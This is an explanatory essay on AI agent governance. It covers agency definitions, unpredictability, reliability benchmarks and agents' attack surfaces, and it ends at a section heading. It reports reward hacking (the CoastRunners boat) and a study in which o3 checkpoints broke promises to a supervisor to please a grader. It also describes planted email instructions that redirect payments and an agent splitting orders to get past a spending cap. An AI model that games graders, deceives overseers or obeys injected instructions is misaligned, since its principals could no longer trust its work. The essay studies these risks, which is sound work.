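# Unpredictability, attack and the gradual loss of human influence: the risk arguments for governing AI agents

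## What an AI agent is and why its risks are argued separately

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions in the world, with little human direction on how to do so. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent given a task may search the web, open files, send messages, run code or spend money before it reports back. Organisations already use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. Agent governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and technical measures meant to manage the effects of these agents.

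Much of the case for governing AI agents rests on three arguments: agents do things nobody foresaw, their tools and memory give attackers more ways in, and people may gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as they hand decisions to agents. The three often appear in one list of risks, but they have different premises and need different evidence, so a reader could accept one and reject the others.

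There is still disagreement about what counts as an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests and metrics, finds no widely accepted definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges the same gap. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works and compared the term to "privacy", which the legal scholar Daniel Solove described as a concept in disarray. They also give an everyday example that is more helpful than most of the definitions. A generative system can draw up a trip itinerary, while an agentic one also makes the bookings and checks that they do not clash with anything else.

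### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) does not count bare foundation models as agents. These are the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and on their own they lack scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A tool is an outside program or service that the agent can call, such as email, a browser, a database or a payment system.

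Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe the result as a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. They use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for extras such as memory; "scaffolding" in its broader sense covers both. They use "plan" for outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, without making any claim about understanding or intent.

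A manufacturer might use an agent to buy its parts. The agent reads suppliers' emails, keeps notes and places orders. The company is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A manager types, "Keep us in bearings through the spring, and stay within budget." The scaffolding passes that sentence to the model, along with a list of the available tools and the agent's notes from earlier weeks. The model writes a plan and then a first step, a request in a fixed format to look up the stock.

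The model cannot open the stock database itself. The scaffolding reads the request, runs the query and adds the answer (for example, three weeks' supply left) to the text that the model receives on its next turn. The model then produces a request to search the inbox for quotes. The search shows that the usual supplier has raised its price, so the model drafts an enquiry to a second supplier. The scaffolding sends it and saves a note, and the loop pauses until a reply comes in. Some turns later, the model produces a request to buy four thousand bearings, and the scaffolding places the order through the company's ordering system.

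Nobody wrote that sequence of steps down beforehand. Under the functional definition in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, this separates an agent from older automation. A script that reorders bearings whenever stock falls below a fixed number also acts without supervision, but it does not revise its behaviour as its observations change. The loop also matters for security because the manager's instruction, the stock figure and the supplier's email all reach the model as text, so an instruction hidden in an email can pass for one from the company.

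What an agent can do depends partly on its model and partly on its permissions. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent gain in ability to developers now training models specifically to make multi-step plans and use tools. IMDA includes permissions in an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools allow. With read access to the inbox and the stock records, the purchasing agent can only advise; it needs write access to the ordering system to buy.

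### Four measures of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), the paper that did most to frame the subject, treats agency as a matter of degree because the boundary is so hard to draw. It names four characteristics that tend to increase agency, particularly in combination, and gives the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, so the user doesn't need to choose the papers but also doesn't get the chance to.

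The table applies the four characteristics to the purchasing agent and to a chatbot that only drafts the company's emails to suppliers.

| Characteristic | What it measures | Chatbot that drafts emails | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how | Low: a buyer asks for one email and says what it should cover | High: the instruction leaves supplier, quantity and timing open |
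| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no human in between | Low: nothing happens until the buyer presses send | High: an order commits the company's money |
| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective | Modest: a suitable letter, with no number to hit | High: a stock level and a budget |
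| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead | Low: each draft stands alone | High: the order in March depends on notes from January |

Both products could use the same model. Most of the difference comes from the scaffolding, the permissions and the breadth of the instruction, all of which the company can change without changing the model. Directness of impact is the easiest to adjust. IMDA describes four settings: a person directs and approves every step; a person approves significant steps, such as a payment; a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount; or nobody approves anything, though someone may audit the record afterwards. A purchasing agent could move through all four in a year as its managers grow used to it. IMDA also warns that approval can become a formality because people tend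 to trust automated output too much.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) had to turn this sliding scale into a yes-or-no test for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Drawing partly on Chan and colleagues' characteristics, they required at least three tool calls without human help, the ability to change things on a computer as well as read them, and a capacity to work from loose instructions. They selected 30 products from 95 candidates. The thresholds are reasonable, but they are conventions. The Index also leaves out systems that a company runs only internally, so the purchasing agent could meet every test of agency and still not be included.

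### Why agency is neither autonomy nor blame

Chan and colleagues distinguish "autonomous" from "agentic", though much writing on the subject uses the words interchangeably. They borrow their definition of autonomy from robotics, where it means the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous in this sense. A welding robot, for example, can run all night unattended. But Chan and colleagues conclude that such robots lack agency, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are there to make.

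That verdict does not quite fit their own scale, on which the robot ought to score high for directness and low for underspecification instead of having no agency at all. The distinction still matters in practice, because a rule triggered by the absence of a human operator would cover both the welding robot and the purchasing agent, although only the agent has any latitude over how it reaches its goal. Terminology also differs between documents. IMDA uses "autonomy" for an agent's freedom to decide when and how to act towards a goal, which is closer to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification.

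Separating agency from moral responsibility answers a more serious worry. Some critics regard AI agency as a myth that hides the people who build, sell and deploy these systems, and that might let them avoid answering for harm. Chan and colleagues share this concern, but they speak of agency to counter a common belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that people who rule out machine agency in principle will not notice when they are giving up their own. They compare the use of these systems to delegation between people, which economists study as principal-agent theory. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even if the employee chose the harmful act.

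On this view, if the purchasing agent buys ten years' supply of bearings, the company is responsible, and perhaps the developer is too. The argument leaves open how to divide the blame between them. But the company cannot excuse itself by saying that it could not fully control the agent's behaviour, because it chose to deploy the agent, and that choice can be wrong.

### How the three arguments entered the literature

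The 2023 paper anticipated several kinds of harm. Its evidence came mostly from game-playing systems, recommendation algorithms and early experiments such as AutoGPT, which fed a language model's output back to it so that it could work through a task in steps.

The paper's first group was systemic and delayed harms, in which no single action looks important but the total does damage. The paper cited evidence that one rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. The second group was collective disempowerment, in which people lose the capacity to decide together how to govern themselves. Humans might lose power altogether as separate groups each hand over functions to agents, or power might collect in the hands of a "coding elite" of developers, executives and investors. The paper stressed that neither outcome is inevitable, because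 both would follow from human decisions. The last group was harms not yet identified, from behaviour that nobody designed. The example was a system that was supposed to race a boat in a video game but kept driving in circles, because circling scored more points than finishing.

Chan and colleagues did not claim that much more agentic systems would arrive soon, but such systems did arrive, and all the products in the Index were available to the public by the end of 2025. This supports the paper's forecast about deployment. It is much weaker evidence about the harms, for which each argument needs its own evidence.

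The 2023 paper barely discusses attackers. *Visibility into AI Agents*, published a year later with the same lead author, Alan Chan, lists malicious use as one of five categories of risk, along with overreliance and disempowerment, delayed and diffuse impacts, risks from many agents interacting, and risks from agents that create further agents. All five involve removing the human from the loop. An agent can take several consequential steps in quick succession before anyone notices, and its results depend less on its user's skill, which helps untrained criminals as much as other untrained users. But the paper mentions attacks on someone else's agent only in passing, as one reason an agent might malfunction.

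*AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 field guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gave security its own heading. It identified the connections between a model and its tools, stored memory, and messages between agents as new places to attack. Specialists call all such places together the attack surface. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds credentials for outside systems and a working state that persists for minutes or hours. The field guide also described how organisations might delegate decisions bit by bit until reversing course became too costly. Its measurements of what agents could do, from December 2024, are out of date. Agents then completed fewer than a fifth of the test tasks that took a person an hour or more, but Reid and colleagues describe rapid gains since, especially in software engineering.

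The usual argument in the literature for treating agents' risks separately is that people have less chance to catch an agent's error before it causes harm. IMDA calls the risks themselves familiar: agents are software, so they inherit software's vulnerabilities, and they run on language models, so they inherit the models' tendency to make things up. But as Staufer and colleagues put it, chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly. If the drafting chatbot writes 40,000 bearings instead of 4,000, a buyer has a chance to catch the mistake before sending the order, but when the purchasing agent makes the same mistake, the order has already gone out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, treats agent failures as a heightened risk for the same reason. The loss of a human check is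 therefore enough to justify separate rules, at least for mistakes and attacks, even if the errors are not new.

### What each risk needs in order to happen

The published lists overlap and divide the subject differently. The arguments are easier to test when sorted by what must be true for the harm to occur.

The risk of unpredictability arises when the agent itself goes wrong, without anyone outside the company intending harm. The purchasing agent might misread a delivery date, or meet its budget target by delaying every order until the next quarter. A more dependable agent or a clearer instruction would prevent the loss.

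Attack and misuse need an adversary. A fraudster might plant an instruction in a supplier's email that makes a company's agent redirect a payment, harming the company that uses it. The adversary might also be the person in charge of the agent, who has it send fake invoices to hundreds of firms, and the agent may work perfectly. Some incidents involve both an attack and a malfunction, since a planted instruction succeeds only if the agent fails to tell it from a real one. But an adversary changes the problem, because an adversary who meets a defence can look for a way round it.

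Gradual loss of influence can arise even when every agent works as intended. Suppose the purchasing agent makes no mistakes and nobody attacks it. Parts arrive on time and cost less than before. The company stops replacing the buyers who retire, its competitors do the same, and the suppliers start using their own agents to handle the emails. After ten years, although no log records a failure, the company would struggle to find anyone on its staff who could judge whether the terms it accepts are good or take the work back.

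## What it means to call an agent unpredictable

The purchasing agent's misread delivery date and its postponed orders would both surprise the company. If the company runs the task again, the agent may well get the date right, but it will probably postpone the orders again, because doing so is an effective way to stay within budget.

People would call the agent unpredictable in both cases. They also use the word for agents that work well until conditions change, and for a limit on what anyone could foresee about a highly capable system, however closely they studied it. These four problems have different causes and different remedies. It is easy to mistake evidence of one problem for evidence of another, and especially easy to apply the mathematical results to problems they don't cover.

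### Different results from identical runs

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same request should always produce the same text.

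A large language model often gives different replies to the same request. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* recounts that the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company's 2025 study attributes the differences mainly to how busy the server is. Servers handle requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round off long decimals, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. After Thinking Machines changed the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies matched, according to *The Unseen Variable*.

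A small divergence between an agent's runs can grow because each output becomes part of the input to the next turn. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two kinds of scaffolding on 500 programming tasks, ten times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero did not prevent this. It also lowered the success rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the scaffolds, apparently because some randomness had been helping the model find solutions.

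Other variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists the behaviour of external services as one source of randomness. The purchasing agent may find a supplier's website working on Monday and down on Tuesday, and changing the model would not fix that.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, conclude that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour at the design stage, because the agent may take a different path on each run and so has no single behaviour to verify. This is true of individual paths, but some facts hold on every path. If the purchasing agent has no access to the payment system, it cannot make a payment on any run. Kaptein and colleagues accept this, but their main concern is harm from a combination of permitted steps, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing a supplier.

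### Means that the instruction leaves open

An agent can also surprise people while doing the same thing on every run. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example, a boat in the video game CoastRunners that circled instead of finishing its race. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

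The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep hitting three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

Researchers use the term reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the people who chose the measure wanted. DeepMind (2020) traces the boat's behaviour to the points for targets. These act as a shaping reward, which is given for progress along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they take a particular mathematical form in which, roughly, any route that leads back to its starting point earns nothing overall. The points in the lagoon did not meet this condition, because the boat earned more of them on every lap.

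The boat's circling was not random, and anyone who had watched one race could have predicted the next. The boat would have received the highest score on a test that measured only whether repeated runs agreed. The program did not malfunction either, which is why Chan and colleagues treat agency as distinct from mistakes or bugs.

Similarly, a purchasing agent whose manager asks for fewer late deliveries might switch to more punctual suppliers, or it might ask the existing ones to promise later dates. The manager can forbid the second method once somebody has thought of it. But specifying every step would recreate the old reordering script that the company adopted the agent to replace.

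Clark and Amodei suggested showing the system how people play, or having people rate its attempts, and thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. They also suggested training it on many similar games, so that it could learn that players generally want to finish the race. But they warned that lessons from old games could mislead in a new one. If leaving the road had only minor consequences in the training games, an agent might leave it just as readily in a game where the consequences were much worse.

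### Conditions unlike those in training

As that warning suggests, an agent can perform well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones, even if the instruction is clear and the outputs never vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call resistance to such a drop in performance "robustness" and measure it by changing the conditions. They make a tool time out, change a date format, or reword the instruction without changing its meaning. The score is the success rate after the change divided by the success rate before it, capped at 1. An agent that completes 90% of its orders normally and 72% after a supplier rearranges its price list would score 0.8.

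Many of these changes look trivial to a person, so nobody thinks to test them. A purchasing agent might handle American dates correctly through months of trials, then read 4/3 on a new British supplier's form as April 3 instead of 4 March. It might make this mistake on every run, but testers would find it only by trying a British form, however often they repeated the old tests.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more worrying possibility, that a large enough model might in theory pursue the intended objective during training and switch to another after deployment. Trouble with date formats can occur without such a switch, but in either case success under training conditions is weak evidence about performance elsewhere.

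### Limits on what anyone could foresee

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know them. The boldest claim is that advanced systems are unpredictable in this sense. The case for it draws on a theorem about computer programs and an observation by a science-fiction writer.

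Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. A property of a program's behavior is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether that program has it.

For example, suppose a checker could examine any program and determine whether it will ever order a million bearings. Take any program, M, and write a new one that runs M, discards whatever M produces, and then orders a million bearings. The new program places the order only if M finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether M finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

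Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, recounts that the writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected an attempt at something similar, replying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

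Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that a person cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If a person could predict those decisions, they could make the same ones, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

### Whether unpredictability is inherent

Together with the point about open means, these ideas support an argument that no amount of engineering will make agents predictable:

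1. People use agents because the agents work out the steps for themselves.
2. Whoever leaves the steps open cannot foresee all of them, and can foresee fewer as agents become more capable.
3. No method of checking can make up for this, because no algorithm can determine how every program will behave.
4. Some of the unforeseen steps will be harmful, and an agent can take them before anyone has a chance to object.
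5. Unforeseen harm will therefore remain however well developers build and test their agents, and rules must allow for it.

The appeal to Rice's theorem is the weakest part of the argument. The theorem concerns a method that must work on every possible program, including programs designed to defeat it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that it does not prevent anyone from establishing that a particular program has a particular property, which is what a company wants to establish about its purchasing agent. Fox also shows that the theorem does not cover properties that depend on how a program computes, such as a limit on its running time, although some of those are undecidable for other reasons.

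Melo and colleagues also describe systems that people could verify. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input size is also fixed, someone could in principle check the output for every input, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. At eight bits per character, there are more than 10<sup>240</sup> possible emails of just 100 characters. A more practical method is to put a filter after the model that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This guarantees that the outputs meet the filter's standard, but the standard can be difficult to write, because a rule like "no bad bargains" is much harder to specify than "no order above $5,000".

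An agent complicates this because it runs the model in a loop. The loop may run indefinitely even if each calculation finishes, and a filter that approves each output separately does not check the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such restrictions achieve less than they seem to. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take more computing than is feasible. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, but at about 10<sup>44</sup> there are too many to search. Checking a property across all finite systems is again undecidable. And if a system can rewrite its own code without restriction, no algorithm can determine in general whether a property that holds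 now will still hold after the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita adds that nobody can therefore certify once and for all that such systems will stay safe, though this doesn't make them unsafe.

The result about rewriting matters more for agents that build their own tools than for the purchasing agent, whose notes change every week but are input to a program that stays the same. Kaptein and colleagues observe that most agents now in use in companies cannot run code without constraints. For agents that don't build their own tools, the obstacle is the large number of situations to check, which designers can reduce by giving an agent fewer things it can do.

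### Predicting the result without the moves

Vinge's argument also has limits, several of which its defenders acknowledge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people predicting "without machine aid". The argument fails at noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn the best moves. A company can also use a machine to predict its agent's behaviour, for instance by running a copy of the agent on last month's emails and seeing what it buys. This works well as long as next month's emails are similar.

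Yampolskiy's proof shows only that a person cannot predict every decision, not how many they can predict, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical methods can do better than chance. The paper also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects economic rationality to make some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents predictable. Similarly, if two suppliers offer identical bearings, an agent told to save money will probably buy the cheaper ones.

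People can often predict the result of an agent's moves without predicting the moves themselves. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its next move, but they could expect it to play to win. This may look like ordinary statistics, and a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can predict a single coin toss either, although anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads.

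Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty describes a hypothetical chess program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer is equally unsure of the next move whichever program is playing. But a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while a surprising move from Deep Blue probably means it has found something the observer missed. Someone who trusts a system's skill will therefore become more confident that it will succeed when it does something strange.

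The ability to predict an agent's results helps only as far as its stated goal includes what people want. In chess it does, because winning is all that anyone asks of the program. The boat in CoastRunners also produced a predictable result, a high score, but the score was not what the researchers cared about. Yampolskiy notes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and thinks that most of them are unsafe, usually because of side effects. If a very capable purchasing agent's only goal is a low parts bill, its company can be confident that the bill will be low, but much less confident about the quality of the parts or how the suppliers will feel about the company afterwards.

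### Consistent machines and inconsistent people

Removing the variation between runs would let investigators replay a failure exactly. It would help less with prediction, because a fixed rule can still be very sensitive to small differences in its input. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, in which the ball follows fixed physical laws but any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks that the ball bounces off. An agent's sensitivity is harder to measure, but an agent also works with inputs that nobody knows beforehand, such as the wording of a supplier's next email.

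A different response is that people are unpredictable too, and companies employ them anyway. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, see "inherent variability" in agents as a risk that grows with the agents' control. But they note that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent, and that agents could be more consistent than people in jobs such as customer support.

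The comparison shows that unpredictability alone is no reason to ban agents. But companies have long experience of managing unpredictable people. A human buyer has a manager, a contract and a reputation to lose, and colleagues know roughly what mistakes buyers make. An agent's mistakes may be less familiar. If thousands of companies use the same model, a weakness with British dates could also affect all of them at once, whereas thousands of human buyers would mostly make different mistakes at different times. However, a company can test an agent more thoroughly than an employee, by giving it the same task a hundred times before trusting it with any money.

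### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even a low error rate becomes a problem when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 99% per step, an agent has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and a 37% chance of completing 100.

If the agent or its scaffolding corrects nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 90%. For a task ten times as long, the chance would fall back to 37%.

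Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the supplier database is down in one run out of a hundred, so that every step in that run fails, while all the other runs are perfect. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but 99% of runs also finish without an error. Repairs can also be less effective than the calculation assumes. An agent that misreads a British date may misread it again when it checks its work, and noticing a wrong order is not much use once the supplier has shipped it.

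An average success rate also doesn't show how predictable an agent is. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, but only the second gets the same result every time it repeats a task. The last row of the table uses a measure of predictability from Rabanser and colleagues, the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. It equals 1 when the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time on every task.

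| | 90% success on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, always fails on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of eight successes in a row on a task | 43% | 90% |
| Chance of at least one success in eight attempts | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Which agent is better depends on the work. For writing code that an automatic test can check, the erratic agent is better because it can try again until the code passes. For paying suppliers, where every attempt has consequences, a company would do better with the consistent agent, provided it can identify the tasks that the agent fails and give them to a person. It could find those tasks by testing each one repeatedly, or by asking the agent how confident it is, though asking works only if the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right. An agent that fails every task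 would also score 1 for consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested fall between these extremes. One solved 34.4% of its programming tasks on an average attempt and 15.5% on all five attempts. With a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them all five times. If it had been perfectly consistent, it would have solved 34.4% all five times. A stronger agent averaged 63.5% and solved 49.1% all five times, where equal chances on every task would have given about 10%. Both agents could solve some tasks reliably, but luck played a large part in whether they solved others.

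### What engineering can remove

Engineers can remove the variation that comes from the model's own calculations, as Thinking Machines showed, though they may not always want to. They can make agents less fragile in new conditions by training and testing them more widely, but suppliers will keep inventing new forms, so some fragility will always remain. As long as people delegate tasks, they will also leave the agent some choice in how to do them. A company can narrow that choice with clearer instructions and fewer permissions, but each restriction also stops the agent from doing some of the work it was meant to do.

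The limits in principle are permanent too. No future discovery will produce a checker that works on every program, and unaided people will not foresee every move of a system that is much more capable than they are. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That is probably right if safety means a guarantee against every possible harm, but the same is true of most machinery. The argument does not rule out guarantees against particular harms. A company may not know which supplier its agent will choose and still know that no single order will exceed $5,000, because the ordering system rejects anything larger. That guarantee depends on the ordering system, which is far simpler than the agent and which engineers can check thoroughly. It would not stop the agent from splitting a $50,000 purchase into ten orders unless the system also capped the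 total.

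## What tests and incidents show about unexpected behaviour

Most tests of AI agents run each task once and report the share of tasks completed. That figure doesn't measure how consistent an agent is or how much harm its failures do, so some researchers now repeat and vary each task to measure both. Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also published a series of reports about agents doing things nobody had asked for on real computer systems. These incidents affected real organisations, but outsiders can rarely tell how many uneventful runs took place around them. The experiments do count every run, though their tasks are artificial.

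### Repeating and rewording a task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general errands that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench puts the agent on an airline's customer service desk, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions, then varied them.

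| What they measured | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome every time | Five identical runs of each task | Low for all models, with little improvement; small models often matched or beat large ones |
| Tolerance for rewording | Five paraphrases of each instruction | Large differences between models; modest gains in the newest |
| Tolerance for technical trouble | Tool errors at a fixed 20% probability; changed data formats | Already high for most models |
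| Calibration | Whether 80% confidence goes with 80% success | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | Better on τ-bench; flat or worse on GAIA |
| Keeping to the rules | A language model checked the airline transcripts for violations | Far fewer violations in the newest models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but the order varied. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models are often less consistent because they have more ways to solve a problem.

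The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to anyone supervising an agent. Suppose the purchasing agent reports 90% confidence in every order and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its manager cannot tell which orders to check. Identifying the wrong 10% requires discrimination, which has improved less than calibration.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one kind of scaffolding for each. It also found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks used in earlier testing. These errors caused some of the measured unpredictability. When the researchers dropped the faulty tasks, almost all the agents' predictability scores rose, because an agent that was confident and right no longer counted as overconfident.

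Rabanser and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. This is weak evidence about agents, because a company's study of public opinion can show what people worry about but not how often an agent gets an order wrong.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, summarises each model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model has a given chance of success. METR (2026) fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and reads the horizon for a success rate *p* from this formula:

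horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>

Here *h* is the horizon at 50% success, and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a horizon at 80% success of *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, which is always shorter than *h*.

METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post. By February 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Task length had grown more than sixfold at the 50% rate and about two and a half times at the 80% rate. A manager who accepted even odds could hand over nearly two days' work, but only about an hour's if they wanted four successes in five.

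Under METR's formula, a wider gap between the two horizons means a smaller *β*. Success then declines more gradually with task length, so the agent fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, and the manager is less able to predict from a job's length whether the agent will succeed. A commenter in the forum discussion *METR Time Horizons* remarked that the two thresholds had previously moved together, and that the higher one matters when a user cannot easily verify success or when failure has serious consequences. Both conditions apply when an agent buys parts.

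I would not lean hard on the exact ratio.

The two estimates come from different versions of METR's task set, and the February figures predate METR's correction to its curve-fitting on 3 March 2026. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, which makes the longest horizons the least certain. Models have improved further since then.

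### Random errors and consistent ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error recurs on every run and how much is random. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

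The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The random share of errors was markedly larger in the long attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

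As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed as random or became more random on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. A model can become more incoherent while making less of both kinds of error, because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. If total error falls from 0.20 to 0.08 while variance falls from 0.05 to 0.04, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

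Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support the comparison with accidents better than they rule out the pursuit of wrong goals, because a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question counts as biased even though it is not pursuing a goal. Pooling several attempts also reduced the random errors. This is useful for questions whose answers can be combined, but less so for payments, because the first attempt already moves the money.

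### Models that aim at the grader

Repeating a test cannot reveal every kind of unpredictability. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work, and the model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. As long as the two are the same, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

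The researchers showed the documents to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The tendency to side with the grader had grown during training. Before seeing any documents, the late version broke the promise at a rate close to 87%.

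The percentages come from models in a state that OpenAI does not release, but they show how a model could pass every test its developers set and still act differently once its information about the grader changed. The purchasing agent could likewise place faultless orders for a year only because it treated every order as one that somebody would check.

### A deleted database and a breached Medicare portal

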